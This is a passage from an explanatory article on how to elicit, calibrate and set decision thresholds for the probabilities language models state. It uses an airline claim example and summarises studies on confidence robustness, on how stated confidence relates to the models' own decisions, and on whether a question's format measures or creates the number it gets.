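| Subtracting the same amount from each | 0.503 | 0.303 | 0.193 | Reject |
| Undoing a pull towards one half | 0.569 | 0.292 | 0.139 | Reject |

The last row assumes that each answer is 0.14 plus 0.72 times the probability from the evidence, the formula that fits some of Jev's averages. All three corrected sets sum to one, so the airline can't use coherence to choose among them. It needs past claims with known causes to find out which correction suits the model.

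### Deriving the threshold from costs

The airline also needs a reason for choosing 0.50. Rejecting the claim is a mistake if weather was not the main cause, and paying it is a mistake if weather was. If p is the probability of weather, rejecting costs less on average when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong rejection < p × cost of a wrong payment,

which rearranges to

p > cost of a wrong rejection / (cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a wrong payment).

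A threshold of 0.50 is right only if the two mistakes are equally costly. If a wrong rejection costs $600, including the harm to the passenger, and a wrong payment costs $300, the threshold is 600 / 900 = 0.67. All four values for weather are below 0.67, so the airline should pay the claim whichever correction it uses. The choice of correction affects the decision only when the threshold falls between the corrected values.

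A third option, such as sending the claim to staff for review, creates two thresholds. If a review costs $60 and always finds the right answer, automatic rejection is cheapest when (1 − p) × 600 is below 60, so when p is above 0.90. Automatic payment is cheapest when p × 300 is below 60, so when p is below 0.20. Staff should review everything in between, including this claim.

### Why the threshold needs testing

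The formula works only if p matches how often weather is the cause. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show what happens when it does not in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero for declining. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

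The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100 and the threshold 0.99. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

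All ten models improved this way, so it is better to have a program apply the threshold than to leave the decision to the model. But all ten scores were still negative, which is worse than the zero a model would have scored by never answering. The stated confidences were so inflated that even the correct formula let through too many wrong answers.

The remedy is to set the cut-off using past cases, with the question in exactly the format that the program will use. Suppose the airline tests its software on old claims with known causes. When the model answers a separate question about weather, weather was the cause in 67% of the claims to which it gives a probability of about 0.80. When the model gives a full distribution over causes, weather was the cause in 67% of the claims to which it gives about 0.60. If the airline's costs justify acting at a 67% chance of weather, the cut-off should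 be 0.80 for the separate question and 0.60 for the full distribution.

The old claims should also be about as difficult as the new ones, because each format's calibration varies with question difficulty. The test needs enough claims near the cut-off. With 50 such claims, the 95% margin of error on a share of 67% is 13 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is 6.5 points.

### How the request changes the number

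A programmer who rewrites the prompt after this test may need to run the test again. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much stated confidence depends on the prompt. They tested 11 models on four sets of short factual questions in English, each with 1,000 test questions. Most of the models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

The researchers asked for confidence in seven ways. Three prompts asked for a "probability" on different scales: 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10. Two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 expressions from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", once as a plain list and once as lettered options. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

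robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the confidences for one question.

Robustness was 0.913, so the stated confidence in an answer typically varied by about 9 percentage points when the request for confidence changed. When the researchers instead used ten wordings of the instruction to answer the question, robustness was 0.986, a variation of about 1.4 points. They compared only wordings that produced the same answer. If the cut-off for acting is 0.67, a variation of 9 points is enough to reverse many decisions.

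Switching to verbal expressions changed the stated confidences more than changing the scale or the key word did. Part of this effect comes from converting the words to numbers. "Almost certain" becomes 0.95, so a model that writes 1.00 as a number can't match it in words. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially with the lettered options. Larger models also tended to be more consistent when only the instruction to answer changed.

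But some cases are more extreme than the average. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked to identify titanium from a description, with the instruction to answer worded ten ways. It answered correctly every time, but stated a confidence of 1.00 with five of the wordings and 0.00 with the other five.

A steady number isn't necessarily informative, since a model that always states 0.90 is perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, or how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. It was only 0.06 for stated confidence, compared with 0.23 for the token probability of "true". So a model may name a different cause each time someone asks, yet state almost the same confidence.

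Stated confidence can score well on ordinary calibration tests without helping to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In one simulation, every answer to a question received the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. The calibration error was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83, although the confidence contained no information about which answer to a given question was right. A program that has to choose between several answers to one question should therefore be tested on that task.

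### Comparing the number with the model's own choices

A stated probability might also leave out something the model uses when it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* with four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. In one session, a model read a patient's details and stated the probability of the condition. In a separate session, it read the same details and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

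If the stated probability contains everything the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill, the model's choice of whether to diagnose should add no information about the patient's true condition. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.30 and diagnoses half of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the choice contains information about illness that the stated probability does not. This test does not require assuming how the model weighs false diagnoses against missed ones.

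The second test checks whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model moves towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Both tests are necessary because a model that chose actions and stated probabilities at random would pass the first, since its choices carry no information.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices revealed information that their stated probabilities did not, but only a little for the strongest models. An earlier version of the study reports, for each model, how much better the researchers could predict its choice from its stated probability when they also knew the patient's true condition. A value of zero means that the choice revealed nothing more about the condition than the stated probability did.

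| Condition | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Colic | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 4.7% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.2% | 2.8% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

More reasoning made GPT-5's stated probabilities a more complete summary in all four problems. But the gap for colic was still 11.5%, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. The models that did best on these tests did not always state the most consistent probabilities. A user who has checked that a model's probabilities are consistent with each other still has to check whether they match its decisions.

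When a model isn't asked for a probability, the text it writes can diverge much further from its stated answers. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on the mental health of hospital workers, which implied that a worker called Sam was more likely to have burnout (14.6%) than anxiety (10.5%). When a multiple-choice question asked for the probability of anxiety, the model assigned a token probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. But when it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it assigned a token probability of 99.08% to "anxiety".

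The model's error was naming the wrong condition. The size of that last number was not an error, because a perfect model would have put nearly all the probability on "burnout". The same contrast appeared in many of the ten open-weight models in the current version of the study. Mondal and colleagues chose them to represent the state of the art in late 2025, but several, including this Llama model, came out in 2024 and are now outdated. A program that acts on a written recommendation should test the recommendation itself, because the model may state a correct probability elsewhere in the conversation without using it.

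Stated confidence may also partly measure a model's commitment to its answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

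This gap could arise even if confidence measured only correctness, because a number used to make a decision will predict that decision well. For the four models that did not reason before answering, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In these models, high stated confidence therefore partly indicates that the model is likely to stand by its answer.

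These models declined to answer in 4% to 83% of cases, while those in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' study almost never did. The two results are compatible because a model can withhold the answers it is least confident in without becoming more cautious when the penalty rises.

### Does a format measure a belief or create it?

Researchers can interpret this evidence in two ways. A model may have a stable belief about each case that formats measure imperfectly, as two badly adjusted scales show different weights for the same suitcase. Or the format may partly create the number, so that the different answers don't reflect a single belief.

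The best evidence for a stable belief comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decision prompts included equivalent instructions, such as acting above a probability of 33%, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet at odds of 2 to 1.

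The researchers inferred one number z for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their model is

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b are constants for each prompt. With a = 0, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is 0.50. With a = 1 and b = 2, that point is 0.38. Two prompts can therefore lead to different decisions about a case even though both depend on the same belief.

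For the most capable models, the single number per case, z, correctly predicted the order of 80% to 95% of pairs of responses. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions were much worse for weaker models, which sometimes seemed to use different numerical scales for different prompts. Stated probabilities were among the better measurements of z, particularly in capable models.

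Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms a representation of its confidence just after its answer, before it reads the request to state that confidence. When they replaced this representation with one from a question the model had been more confident about, the stated confidence rose, although the question and answer stayed the same. The representation also contained information that token probabilities did not. These results support the idea that the model retrieves an existing representation of its confidence when asked, but the request could still affect how the model turns it into a number.

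Most of the evidence that question formats create the probabilities models state comes from questions with several options. The table shows how well each interpretation explains some of the main findings.

| Finding | Formats measure a stable belief | Formats partly create the number |
|---|---|---|
| One number predicts 16 responses in strong models | Explains it | Explains it only if the 16 prompts have similar effects |
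| Gemma's confidence exists before the request | Explains it | Explains only later changes to the number |
| Confidence in an answer is higher when it stands alone than in a distribution | Explains it as a difference in scale | Explains it |
| An unrelated option changes Jev's odds between two others | Explains it only if the added option distorts the measurement | Explains it |
| A merged option gets less than one of its members | Explains it only if the model misunderstands "A or B" | Explains it |

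The two bodies of evidence hardly overlap. Smolin and Wilder studied yes-or-no unknowns without changing the list of outcomes, while most of the regrouping results come from small or specialized models. A stable belief better explains how the strongest models handle yes-or-no questions. When there are many options, especially in smaller models, the format seems to influence the answer. Regrouping the outcomes for the strongest models and inferring z from each version would test the two explanations directly.

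Users can compare two formats on their own cases by checking whether both rank the cases in the same order. If three flights get probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 in one format and 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 in the other, the formats may differ only in scale, and a correction based on past cases can convert one into the other. If the second format instead gives 0.55, 0.70 and 0.40, rescaling can't convert one into the other, because the first two flights have swapped places. Users should also ask the question several times in each format, since noise alone can swap cases with similar probabilities.

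Even a stable belief may last only for one conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, continued from that point several times, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. A reported probability therefore applies to a particular run of a particular model.

### What to record beside a probability

Other people can judge or reproduce a probability only if they know how someone obtained it. The example uses invented details to continue the airline's claim.

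| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version, date and reasoning setting | Version 2.1, December 1, 2026, reasoning on |
| Exact prompt, including the scale, the listed outcomes and any other numbers | "Is it true that the main cause was bad weather?", 0 to 1, three causes defined, no earlier estimate |
| Readout and session | Written probability, a fresh session for each cause |
| Number of runs and their spread | Five runs, weather between 0.52 and 0.58 |
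| Raw answers and any correction | 0.55, 0.35 and 0.24, not normalized |
| Test on past cases in the same format | 200 claims with stated probabilities near 0.80, weather the cause in 67% |
| Costs, cut-off and action | $600 and $300, cut-off 0.80, claim paid |
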